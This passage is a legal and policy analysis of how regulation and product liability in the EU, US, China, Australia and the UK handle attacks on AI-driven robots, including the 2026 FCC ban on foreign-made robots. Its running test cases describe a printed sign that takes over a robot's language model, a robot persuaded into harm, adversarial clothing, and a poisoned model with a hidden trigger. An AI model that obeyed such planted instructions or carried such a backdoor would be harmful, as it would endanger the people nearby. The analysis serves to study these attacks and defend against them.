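A hospital robot that carries linen works near patients and may use the same lifts and network as medical equipment. In 2022 the security company Cynerio disclosed five flaws in Aethon's TUG robots, which carry linen, meals and medicines. The worst of them let an attacker on the network control the robots without logging in. A robot that only carries linen isn't a medical device, because moving sheets has no medical purpose, so Section 524B wouldn't normally apply to it. If its maker added a function that measures patients' temperature, at least that function could become a medical device, although the robot's motors and the danger it poses in the corridor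 would be the same.

The hospital can make up for part of this by putting the robot on a separate network, demanding a list of software components in the purchase contract and keeping someone responsible for updates. EU cybersecurity law already requires larger hospitals to manage the risks from their suppliers.

A humanoid that packs boxes in a factory by day and does housework for a paying family at night is the hardest to classify. It probably still counts as machinery, because it isn't only for domestic use. The EU's general product safety law also covers products that consumers are likely to use as part of a service. Rules therefore cover the humanoid in both places, but no authority has to approve it for both. A risk assessment written for trained adults is also a poor guide to the risks a toddler would face in a kitchen.

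Moving a robot between a home and a factory also creates a new route for an attack. Someone in the household could tamper with the robot overnight, and the factory would connect it to its network in the morning. Separate threat analyses for the home and the factory could each miss this. The car rules do consider hired vehicles that pass from one user to the next, but only the risk that personal data will leak.

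### What general-purpose robots could borrow

Most of the organisational duties aren't specific to vehicles or medical devices. An authority could audit how a humanoid's maker finds threats, checks suppliers, tests its protections and handles reports, whatever the robot does. The packing company would have learned from a list of software components which public model its robot contained, but not that someone had poisoned the model. Software identification numbers, yearly reports and monitoring until the last machine is out of use would also work for robots. So would a shared threat list, if it included deceptive signs, patterns and jailbreaks.

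These duties cost money, and many robot makers are small. Vehicle law is a precedent here too, since it gave carmakers with small production runs two more years before the security rules applied to their new vehicle types.

Scenario testing is much harder to transfer to general-purpose robots. An authority can ask whether a robotaxi's maker tested the junctions, speeds and weather in its operational design domain, but nobody could write a comparable list for a robot that accepts any household request. The careful driver is a useful benchmark because millions of people perform the same task under shared rules. There is no equivalent for a machine that cooks, lifts an elderly person and looks after a dog. Medical reviewers weigh a device's risks against its benefit for a stated purpose, which a general-purpose robot doesn't have.

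Manufacturers could avoid part of this problem by asking for approval one setting at a time. The humanoid might have a factory mode with faster movements and a home mode with strict limits on speed and force, and start in home mode whenever it couldn't confirm where it was. The switch between modes would need the strongest protection, because an attacker who made a kitchen look like a factory could trigger the faster movements in a home. Perlo and colleagues also warn that current safety testing is poorly suited to highly autonomous robots that keep learning. An approval tied to a software version means little if the model changes every night, so a manufacturer that wanted such an approval would have to freeze the model between approved updates.

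## Rules outside Europe: bans by origin, national standards and employers' duties

Authorities that approve cars and medical devices examine the product, or at least its documents, before sale. A government can also try to make robots more secure without examining any of them. In July 2026 the United States barred most new foreign-made robots from its market. China is writing national standards, most of them voluntary. Australia relies largely on the businesses that use robots, and they must keep people safe no matter who built the machines.

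### The American decision on foreign-produced robots

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, before anyone can import, market or sell them. The FCC can't authorise anything on its "Covered List" of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. On 28 July 2026 it added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list. According to the FCC's notice DA 26-786, *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), the agency had to add them because a 2019 law requires it to list any equipment identified in certain national security determinations, and a White House interagency body had sent it such a determination about these robots the day before.

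The FCC adopted the determination's definitions, which Mondaq sets out in full. An advanced robotic device is a mobile machine that:

- can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground;
- operates at a distance from a human operator, on commands or sensor data;
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station; and
- contains a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

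The software includes the weights of AI models and can run on the robot or on a remote server. Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* points out that Bluetooth is fast enough to count as the network connection. The category therefore covers much more than humanoids and robot dogs. The FCC has confirmed that it includes robot vacuums and lawn mowers, according to the National Law Review.

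The definition excludes connected road vehicles, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed robots such as factory arms. Drones have had their own entry on the list since December 2025.

A robot is "foreign-produced" unless it qualifies as a "domestic end product" under the rules for the Buy American Act, a law on government purchasing. To qualify, it must be manufactured in the US, and American components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost, or 75% from 2029. A humanoid assembled in Ohio from mostly Japanese parts would count as foreign-produced. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) warns manufacturers not to confuse this test with the Pentagon's own purchasing rules, which give credit for parts from certain allies. The decision names no country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced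 Technology in the Crosshairs* describes it as widely understood to target China.

The restriction applies to new models. According to the FCC's fact sheet (2026), shops can keep selling models it authorised earlier, owners can keep using theirs, and the decision doesn't affect purchases by federal agencies. A robot that was already in a warehouse on 28 July but had no authorisation can't go on sale.

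FCC rules also restrict changes to listed equipment, which would have made even a security patch for an older robot illegal. The FCC therefore issued a waiver the same day. It allows software and firmware updates that protect consumers, such as patches for vulnerabilities, until at least 1 January 2029. Hardware changes need a separate waiver.

### Approvals since July

The Department of War, the current administration's name for the Defense Department, can exempt a robot or a whole class of robots through a "conditional approval". The manufacturer must apply by 1 January 2028 and disclose its owners and directors, a detailed bill of materials, the country of origin of every component and of the software, and who is responsible for updates. It must also submit a dated plan to move manufacturing to the US, with figures for investment, hiring and factory space, and report its progress every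 quarter. Sidley notes that a company that breaks these commitments can lose the approval and the right to apply again.

The first two approvals went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robotic lawn mowers, on 9 September 2026, and to ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots, on 18 September. According to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*, neither has an expiry date, and each lasts as long as the company keeps to its plan, subject to "updated vetting of the products". Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) reports that five more companies had approvals by 26 October. Four were American, including Matic, which makes a robotic floor cleaner. The fifth was T-Robotics of South Korea, whose approval covers its entire class of automated guided vehicles.

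On 22 October the FCC granted its first hardware waiver for robots. The one-year waiver lets Intel modify guided vehicles already in use in its factories. The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) points out that the FCC kept even the nature of the changes confidential, so other companies can't tell what it is likely to allow.

In July the FCC proposed lowering the limit from 4,000 to 40 on the number of foreign robots that a company can import for research and development without authorisation. Forty would be enough for most security researchers (Laflamme demonstrated his Bluetooth takeover on four robots), but perhaps not for a company that trains models on a large fleet.

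### Does origin measure security?

The government argues that foreign robots create two risks: dependence on foreign suppliers, and attacks that steal data or take control of the machines. Its determination cites three cases.

- In early 2026 a researcher found that he could reach the cameras, microphones and floor plans of thousands of household robots.
- UniPwn, the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots, could spread from one robot to the next.
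- An apparent backdoor in Unitree's Go1 robot dog gave anyone with the right key full remote control.

The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the FCC's documents don't identify any confirmed campaign of attacks on robots in use. A government needn't wait for one before acting, but as a security measure the ban depends on four claims: that foreign production gives a hostile state a way to access the robots, that component costs identify the robots with this problem, that keeping out new models reduces the danger, and that the robots still allowed are secure enough.

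The claim about hostile states is the most convincing of these, at least for China. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Under rules from 2021, makers of network products must report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days, so the government may learn of a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Alias Robotics' *Our research on humanoid robot security made it to the U.S. Senate* describes a Unitree humanoid that continuously sent data to a remote server without clearly telling its user. Product testing can't fully deal with this danger because the manufacturer can change a robot's behaviour with an update after the robot has been tested, which is a good reason to care who controls the manufacturer.

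It isn't a good reason to treat Sweden like China. The government could reply that depending on any foreign supplier is risky in a crisis, but that is an argument for domestic factories, and it would apply equally to robots nobody could hack.

Component costs are a poor guide to who controls a robot. Suppose an American company builds a humanoid from parts that cost $10,000, of which $7,000 goes on American motors, batteries and frame parts. The domestic share is 70%, so the robot passes the cost test until the end of 2028. Its foreign parts include a $20 radio module through which an attacker could reach the robot, but switching to an American module would raise the share to only 70.2%. The company may also have downloaded the robot's VLA for free from a foreign developer, which adds nothing to the cost of components. A robot with entirely American software but expensive Japanese motors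 would fail the test. The Department of War asks where the software comes from only when a robot has failed the cost test and needs an approval.

Two other American rules depend more on who controls the supplier. The Commerce Department's rule on connected cars restricts software and communications hardware with links to China or Russia. Since 13 October 2026, the FCC has refused to authorise certain devices with "logic-bearing" components from companies named on the Covered List, such as Huawei, wherever the device was built. That rule could cover a $20 module. However, a robot maker doesn't become a named company just because its robots are foreign-produced.

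Keeping out new models reduces the danger only slowly, because foreign robots authorised earlier stay on sale, possibly including models with the flaws that the determination cites. Cooley (2026) reports that the determination also cites insecure updates over the internet as a concern, yet the waiver lets the same foreign manufacturers keep sending updates. The waiver is sensible, because leaving robots unpatched would be worse, but a hostile manufacturer could still use an update to attack.

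The freeze on hardware may even prevent safety improvements. Suppose the maker of a foreign delivery robot wants to add a radar so that the robot checks for traffic before it obeys a sign. According to Cooley, hardware changes under a waiver shouldn't improve the robot's capability or alter its functionality, and a new radar would do both. The maker could design a new model instead, but that would need a conditional approval.

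The claim that the remaining robots are secure enough has the least support. The decision sets no security requirements for a robot that counts as American. Ghost Robotics is based in Philadelphia, and its robot dog let anyone on its internal Wi-Fi open the control page and steer it. The table shows how little the ban would do in the test cases, assuming the factory arm and the packing robot are fixed in place.

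| Test case | Does the ban cover this kind of robot? | Would an American robot prevent the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth takeover | Yes | Only if its maker wrote better Bluetooth software |
| Printed sign | Yes | No, it may use the same language model |
| Patterned vest | No, because the arm is fixed | No |
| Persuaded home robot | Yes | No |
| Poisoned model | No, because the arm is fixed | No, its maker can download the same model |

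The ban is best suited to stopping hostile manufacturers, and none of the five cases involves one. Failing to stop a different kind of attack doesn't make the ban useless. Much of the government's case for it concerns spying. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* quotes the determination on laser, thermal and acoustic sensors that can map their surroundings for foreign intelligence services. The ban may keep some of those sensors out of American homes without making the robots there any harder to deceive.

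The approvals have a similar weakness, because the published list of what applicants must submit doesn't mention a penetration test or a trial with adversarial inputs, though the Department may ask for more. Sidley describes the process as industrial policy, since it has a national security agency review commitments on investment and jobs. UC Today's *US Targets Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Hacking Fears* reports that the drone and robotics association AUVSI called the restrictions "necessary" but not sufficient. AUVSI asked Congress to write the ban into law and to invest in American robotics, neither of which would require testing.

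### What else applies in the United States

The American document that deals most directly with attacks that deceive models is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks such as poisoning and inputs that cause errors, and describes the limits of known defences. Companies can use it to plan tests. NIST's guidelines for connected devices have more force, because a 2020 law generally stops federal agencies from buying devices that don't meet them. Those guidelines mostly cover matters such as access control, data protection and updates.

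US employers do have binding duties under workplace safety law. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots, but the "general duty clause" of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to protect employees from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. To win a case under this clause, OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

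A hazard can come from someone else's deliberate act. In *Integra Health Management* (2019), the commission that reviews OSHA's decisions upheld a citation after a client with a history of violence killed a visiting employee. By analogy, an employer who knew that printed patterns could hide workers from a robot's camera, and did nothing, might be cited even though outsiders designed the patterns. An employer who had never heard of backdoors in VLAs would have a much better defence in the poisoned-model case, unless its industry already recognised the danger. The clause protects only employees, so it doesn't help the shopper whom the hijacked humanoid hits.

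The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act when a defect in a home robot creates a substantial risk of injury, and a manufacturer that learns of such a defect must report it within 24 hours. In 2018 the commission used "hazardization" for a connected product that was safe when the consumer bought it but became dangerous through a malicious or careless change to its code. The term fits the Bluetooth takeover of a home robot but not a robot persuaded to do harm, whose code nobody has changed. However, a robot that shoves people on request could still be defective in the ordinary sense.

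Congress has considered two measures called the GUARD Act. One is part of the annual defence bill that the House of Representatives passed on 22 July 2026. It would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids from foreign adversaries, including China. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), the practical effect would probably be limited because the Pentagon already has similar restrictions. In August, the bill still needed final passage. Members of both parties introduced the other measure on 3 June. It would make security agencies review humanoids and four-legged robots from China and other countries, with the aim of blocking imports, according to The Washington Times (2026). Neither measure appears to have become law by October 2026. The Commerce Department has also investigated whether robot imports threaten national security,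 and the research centre CSET responded with *Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics and Industrial Machinery*. Such an investigation can lead to tariffs, which would raise the price of foreign robots without protecting them from attack.

### China's standards

China makes most of the world's humanoids, so its standards could influence how robots behave in many other countries. In February 2026 a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a "standard system" for humanoid robots and embodied AI. This plan sorts existing and future standards into six areas, from components and computing to complete robots and their uses. One area is safety and ethics, which the plan treats as relevant throughout a robot's life. The plan doesn't specify what a robot must withstand.

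China's Standardization Law bans making, selling or importing products that fail a mandatory national standard, marked GB. Recommended national standards, marked GB/T, and industry standards are voluntary. They can still become binding if a regulation or contract refers to them, and a company that publicly declares that its product follows one must ensure that it does. China has a recommended standard on information security for service robots, GB/T 45502-2025. For cars, it has a mandatory cybersecurity standard, which has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. It could also adopt a mandatory standard for humanoids, but so far the plan for them mainly coordinates voluntary work.

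China's Cybersecurity Law is already binding. Suppliers of network products may not install malicious programs, and when they discover a security flaw they must fix it, tell users and report it to the authorities. A robot maker would therefore have to fix the flaw behind the Bluetooth takeover and disclose it to users and the authorities. Whether the law covers the printed-sign attack depends, as in Europe, on whether a model's tendency to follow a stranger's written instructions counts as a flaw in the product.

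A Chinese standard that included tests for deceptive signs could protect pedestrians in other countries more than the American ban protects Americans. A manufacturer that changed its model to pass the tests would probably use the same model in its exports.

### Australia's workplace duties

Australian law requires a business to take steps to protect people from its robot. Every state and territory except Victoria has adopted a version of the model Work Health and Safety Act, and Victoria has a similar law of its own. Under the model Act, a business must ensure the health and safety of its workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and its work must not put other people at risk. The Act therefore protects the shopper in the Bluetooth takeover, whereas American workplace law doesn't.

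To decide what is reasonably practicable, a court considers how likely the harm is, how bad it could be, what the business knew or should have known, and what protections were available. It considers cost last, and asks whether it was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Nobody can say how often strangers will attack a particular robot, but a court can apply this test without that figure. Once researchers have published a way to take over a humanoid by Bluetooth, a shopping centre that uses the same model ought to know about it. The centre could install the update, switch off Bluetooth or keep visitors out of reach of the robot's arms, all of which are cheap.

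The employer's duty applies however the attack happened, which is its main advantage over rules based on access or vulnerabilities. In the patterned-vest case, nobody has to decide whether the camera was hacked. The employer should have known not to rely on a single camera whose images are interpreted by machine learning. The model regulations also require a business to control access to the area around a robot that can start automatically, for example with interlocked guards or devices that sense people.

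But a business can only do what is within its power, and the small packing company that can put a guard around its robot probably can't find a backdoor in a VLA. The model Act partly makes up for this by also requiring designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers to make workplace equipment safe as far as reasonably practicable, including by testing it. These duties are as general as the employer's, so without a standard for testing VLAs, a regulator would mostly have to argue about what was reasonable after someone had been hurt. The duties also apply only to equipment that people could reasonably be expected to use at work, so they may not cover the persuaded home robot.

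In 2026 New South Wales passed the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act. It defines a digital work system as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation, an online platform or software, but the new duty is narrower and concerns how such systems allocate work. A business must consider whether they cause excessive workloads, unreasonable performance targets or surveillance, or discrimination. The duty would apply, for example, if warehouse software gave people so little time per crate that they stepped in front of moving robots. For a backdoor attack, such as one in which the sight of a blue mug makes a robot arm break someone's wrist, the regulator would use the older general duty.

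The New South Wales Act also gives union officials a conditional right to inspect relevant digital work systems if they suspect a breach. Before anyone gets hurt, an official might find records of a robot making several unexplained movements. A poisoned model would be harder to detect this way because it can behave normally until its trigger appears.

### The UK's rules for connected consumer products

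The UK has required basic security in connected consumer products since April 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations. The manufacturer of a home robot must:

1. give each robot its own password, or let the user set one, instead of using one default password for all;
2. publish a way for people to report security problems; and
3. publish how long it will provide security updates.

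The third rule sets no minimum period, so a manufacturer can lawfully promise a very short one as long as it says so. Fines for breaches can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The rules don't cover robots sold only to businesses, but they generally cover robots that consumers can also buy.

These rules may not cover even the Bluetooth takeover, because their definition of a password excludes cryptographic keys and the PINs used for Bluetooth pairing. A humanoid with a badly protected key could therefore comply. The manufacturer would still have to give the researcher who found the flaw somewhere to report it. None of the three rules covers what a robot sees or hears.

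Australia adopted nearly the same three requirements for smart devices in 2025 and has applied them since March 2026. For a home robot, they cover its passwords, contact page and update period, but not whether someone can persuade it to push a guest down a step.

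## Who is liable when an attacked robot injures someone

Product liability law determines whether an injured person can get compensation from the company that made a product. After an attack, that company may be the only realistic source of money, because attackers are hard to find and often can't pay.

### What makes a product defective

The EU's main text on liability is the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Under the Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than EU or national law requires. The injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

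Defects, vulnerabilities and breaches of safety rules are different things. A robot vacuum has a vulnerability if a stranger can copy its stored floor plan, but the Directive doesn't compensate for a loss of privacy. A brake that wears out too soon is a defect even if nobody attacks the robot. A manufacturer that loses part of its technical file breaks a rule without making the robot more dangerous. All three can coincide, as when a Bluetooth flaw that the manufacturer should have prevented lets a stranger swing a humanoid's arm.

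Courts must take safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements into account when deciding whether a product is defective. They must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, though the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. The dispute over whether a printed sign is a "malicious attempt" under the Machinery Regulation therefore affects compensation too. An injured cyclist gets the presumption if the court accepts that it is, and can otherwise still argue that the robot was defective because people are entitled to expect a delivery robot to look for traffic.

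The European Union's new *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud. According to its preamble, courts should treat AI providers as manufacturers. The Directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

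A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from software the manufacturer controls, or from the lack of a safety update it could have supplied. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The Directive doesn't itself require updates, but a manufacturer that doesn't fix a dangerous vulnerability may have to pay for the resulting injuries.

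The Directive also prevents a manufacturer from paying less because a third party contributed to the harm. The preamble's example is someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The claimant must still prove a defect, so manufacturers aren't liable for every attack. For example, if someone pushes a well-designed robot off a balcony onto a pedestrian, the manufacturer isn't liable.

Perlo and colleagues ask who is to blame when an autonomous robotic surgeon removes a healthy organ by mistake. If a defect caused the mistake, the Directive can make the robot's maker and the maker of any defective component each liable to the patient for the whole loss. If either maker is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative can also be liable for the whole loss.

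### Which robots the new rules cover

The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and older robots stay under the 1985 directive. The original text said 9 December, which left products first sold that day under neither directive, and the EU corrected it in May. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* suggests that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. An ordinary security patch shouldn't do so, because a modification generally counts as substantial only if the original risk assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the hazard or raises the risk.

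Each member state must write the Directive into its own law, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as the only countries that had finished by late summer. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken initial steps and five had made no known progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), from early November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but Reed Smith gives the number and adoption date of Lithuania's act.

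The Dutch government sent its bill to parliament in February, as Rijksoverheid's *Meer bescherming en rechtszekerheid bij schade door gebrekkige producten* (2026) reports. Austria's draft was still out for consultation, according to Kosmo's *Schluss mit dem 500-Euro-Selbstbehalt*. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, though Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says the responsible department expected to meet it.

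If a country misses the deadline for writing the directive into national law, injured people there are in a weaker position, because they can't sue a private company under the directive itself. Judges must still read existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim may be able to claim damages from the state, but neither is as good as having the new rules.

### A claim by the worker in the patterned vest

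Suppose the factory robot that hit the worker, with its built-in camera, went on sale in Germany in 2027.

The damage is easy to prove. The injured person can claim medical costs and lost income, and compensation for pain and suffering where national law allows it.

He also has a good case that the camera system was defective. It was meant to prevent injuries, and courts must consider any failure of such a product to do so. People wear all sorts of clothes to work, so a vest in the camera's view is foreseeable. If the Machinery Regulation covers the case, he can also argue that a protective device neither stayed effective nor gave a stop command, and ask the court to presume a defect.

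The manufacturer might reply that its instructions told the factory to install a laser scanner as well. Instructions affect how much safety people are entitled to expect, and a prominent warning would help the manufacturer. But EU machine safety law requires manufacturers to design out a danger where they can before they warn about it, and this manufacturer could have included the scanner.

The manufacturer may dispute causation by arguing that a brake failed or that the worker moved too fast for any system to react. The best evidence against this is the vest, which an expert can put on a dummy to test whether the same camera model fails to detect the dummy. The court can also order the manufacturer to disclose its test results, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

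German courts can order disclosure from suppliers that aren't being sued, such as the company that trained the robot's vision model. Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that the law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted at a hearing in April that a national legislature had the power to require this. The Bundestag added the rule anyway. If a supplier refuses, the court can penalise it, but the refusal doesn't create a presumption against the manufacturer.

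Once the worker proves a defect, the court presumes causation if the injury is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The preamble mentions claimants who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The worker's compensation is not reduced if a stranger designed the pattern or his employer relied on one camera, but it could be if he wore the vest to see whether he could fool the robot.

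### Does published research defeat the manufacturer's defence?

The manufacturer's remaining way to avoid liability is the development risk defence, which requires it to prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Finland excludes this defence altogether, but Germany keeps it for robots.

Research on hiding people from cameras seriously weakens this defence. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) showed that a printed board could hide the person holding it from a common detector. *Adversarial T-shirt!* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) did the same with a shirt on a moving person and reported a 57% success rate in physical tests. The Court of Justice held in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997) that the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced, provided it was accessible when the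 product went on sale. Anyone could download both papers for free. A company cannot rely on never having read such research, because what it actually knew is irrelevant.

The manufacturer could argue more narrowly that nobody knew about this particular pattern. Courts rejected similar arguments under the 1985 directive. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a fine crack. The risk of such cracks was well known, so the producer couldn't defend itself by saying it had been unable to find this one. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court held suppliers liable for blood infected with hepatitis C even though, for part of the period, no test could identify the infected bags. By analogy, a manufacturer that could have known that printed patterns hide people can't defend itself by saying it didn't know which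 pattern would do it.

The defence is stronger when the kind of attack is new. Before researchers described backdoors triggered by the position of a robot's arm, for example, a manufacturer could plausibly say that nobody would have looked for one. But the Directive also refers to knowledge while the product was within the manufacturer's control, so a paper published in 2028 can probably defeat the defence for a robot sold in 2027 that still receives updates. The wording is loose enough for the manufacturer to argue that ignorance at the time of sale is sufficient, and no court has ruled on this yet.

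The other test cases raise different problems.

| Test case | Whom the injured person could sue under the Directive | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth takeover | The humanoid's maker, or its importer if the maker is outside the EU | Showing that an attack or malfunction moved the arm |
| Printed sign | The delivery robot's maker | Whether people may expect the robot to check for traffic |
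| Persuaded home robot | The robot's maker | Whether people may expect refusals to withstand a clever story |
| Poisoned model | The packing company, if it built the robot for its own use | National rules that often shield employers from their workers' claims |

The guest in the home can also sue the owner under ordinary law, and the owner's fault doesn't reduce what a liable manufacturer owes the guest. In the poisoned-model case, the Directive exempts whoever offered the model for free outside any business. Anyone who deliberately poisoned the model is liable under ordinary law, though the injured person can sue them only if they can be found.

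### When an attacker's act breaks the chain in US law

American product liability is mostly state law. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In others, the test is whether the product is as safe as consumers would expect. A manufacturer can argue that the attacker's act was a "superseding cause", which breaks the chain of causation between the defect and the injury. This argument generally fails if the attack was foreseeable. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a crime doesn't excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct negligent.

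No American court appears to have decided a case about a hacked robot that injured someone. The nearest comparison may be *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), in which victims argued that Boeing had made its cockpit doors too weak. The judge refused to dismiss the claims, because Boeing should have foreseen the risk of a crash after hijackers broke into the cockpit. He didn't decide whether the doors were defective. The claims failed in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999). Terrorists had made fertiliser into the bomb that exploded at the World Trade Center in 1993, and the court held that their acts broke the chain of causation between the fertiliser's manufacturers and the harm.

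The Bluetooth takeover is closer to the Boeing case, since the attacker takes control of the machine through a weakness in its own barrier. A manufacturer would also struggle to argue that the printed sign was unforeseeable, now that researchers have published similar attacks. But a foreseeable attack doesn't always make the manufacturer liable. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), someone put cyanide in a Tylenol capsule, and the company won because its tamper-resistant packaging was reasonably safe, even though the poisoner got past it. The maker of a robot with good independent protection could make the same argument.

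Some states also protect manufacturers when someone changes a product after sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in a machine's safety guard, and New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't responsible for the resulting injury. An intruder who rewrites a robot's software has arguably changed the product too, although the victim could answer that the robot was insecure when it was sold. Manufacturers have a weaker defence when an attacker misleads the robot with an adversarial input, such as a sign, because the robot itself hasn't been changed.

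Owners of hackable cars have had little success suing before anyone was hurt. Federal appeals courts rejected their claims in *Cahen v. Toyota* (2017) and in *Flynn v. FCA* (2022), a case that followed the Jeep hack, because the owners hadn't shown a real injury of their own. These cases don't settle who is liable after a crash, but they suggest that American liability law puts little pressure on a manufacturer until an attack has hurt someone.

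A victim who wins in court may not receive the full damages. Many states divide responsibility among everyone at fault, though they differ on whether to include the share of someone who caused the harm deliberately. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), which involved no attack, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash and the driver two-thirds. Tesla owed only its third of the compensatory damages, plus punitive damages. If a court divided fault this way between a robot maker and an attacker nobody can find, the victim would not receive the attacker's share.

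### Could liability replace specific rules?

One argument holds that detailed rules about signs and patterns are unnecessary if manufacturers have to pay for the injuries their robots cause, because they then have a reason to prevent those injuries. Manufacturers also know their products better than a regulator does, and can change a design faster than a legislature can change a law.

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), a standard economic treatment, accepts that private knowledge favours liability. It also explains why liability can fail, mainly because some wrongdoers never face a lawsuit and others can't pay. A precaution is worth its cost, c, to society if

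c < Δp × L,

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of an injury and L is the average loss. A manufacturer that cares only about money adds the precaution if

c < q × Δp × L,

where q is the share of the losses it expects to pay. Suppose a second sensor costs €200, prevents one injury per 1,000 robots, and the average injury costs €400,000. The sensor saves €400 per robot, so it is worth having. But if victims recover only a third of their losses, the manufacturer saves about €133 and leaves the sensor out. Reputation, insurers and conscience may change that decision, but liability alone doesn't.

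q may be low partly because victims don't recognise an attack. The Directive helps because a claimant doesn't have to identify the attack. An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use is enough for a defect to be presumed. A packing robot that suddenly breaks a worker's wrist might qualify, even if nobody suspects that the blue mug was involved. But a home robot that shoves a guest looks more like a machine following its owner's orders, so the guest may never think of suing the manufacturer.

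Claimants must also show that their claim is plausible before a court orders disclosure, so Germany's federation of consumer organisations asked for a right to information before a lawsuit. Wagner saw little practical need for this right and recommended suing at once if the manufacturer doesn't cooperate. That advice suits a claimant who already has some evidence and can afford to lose.

By the time an injured person sues, the sign or vest used in the attack may have been thrown away and the robot may have overwritten its camera images. A presumption against a defendant who fails to disclose evidence doesn't help much if the robot never recorded any. The Machinery Regulation requires records of safety decisions to be kept for only some machines, and only for a year, whereas an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

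The manufacturer may also be unable to pay. Many robot companies are young, and a single flaw can affect a whole fleet and could lead to hundreds of claims at once. The Directive doesn't require manufacturers to buy insurance, but it lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable company is insolvent. In a non-binding resolution, the Bundestag has asked the German government to consider a privately funded scheme and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers.

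Finally, courts must decide how much robustness is reasonable. They can do this without a numerical standard when the comparison is simple, for example between a delivery robot that checks for traffic and one that doesn't. It is harder to decide how reliably a robot must detect adversarial patches, or how thoroughly a small company should examine a downloaded vision-language-action model for backdoors. Judges would have to choose between experts after each accident, and a manufacturer designing a robot can't know which expert they will believe.

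In the Tylenol case, the court could compare the packaging with federal rules that regulators wrote after a series of poisonings in 1982, but a court judging a vision-language-action model (VLA) has no comparable rule.

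## Whether these attacks really lack regulatory coverage

According to Failure-First's *Zero of 36* (2026), no law anywhere fully protects the people near a robot that someone has tricked into doing something dangerous. Freshfields' *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026), an overview by a law firm, describes a body of rules that is growing more complex and fragmented. The two disagree less than it seems, because "covered" can mean at least four things:

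- a rule names the attack, as Article 15 of the AI Act names data poisoning;
- a general duty includes the attack, as a duty to sell only safe products includes a robot that shoves people, whatever made it do so;
- a test method exists, so that two laboratories could check the same robot and get similar results;
- an authority can enforce the rule, for example by ordering a recall.

A law can do one of these without the others. Article 15 names model poisoning but doesn't apply to the small company's packing robot. Australian workplace law doesn't name any attack on robots, but a regulator can prosecute a business that ignored an obvious danger from such an attack.

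### Thirty-six families of attack

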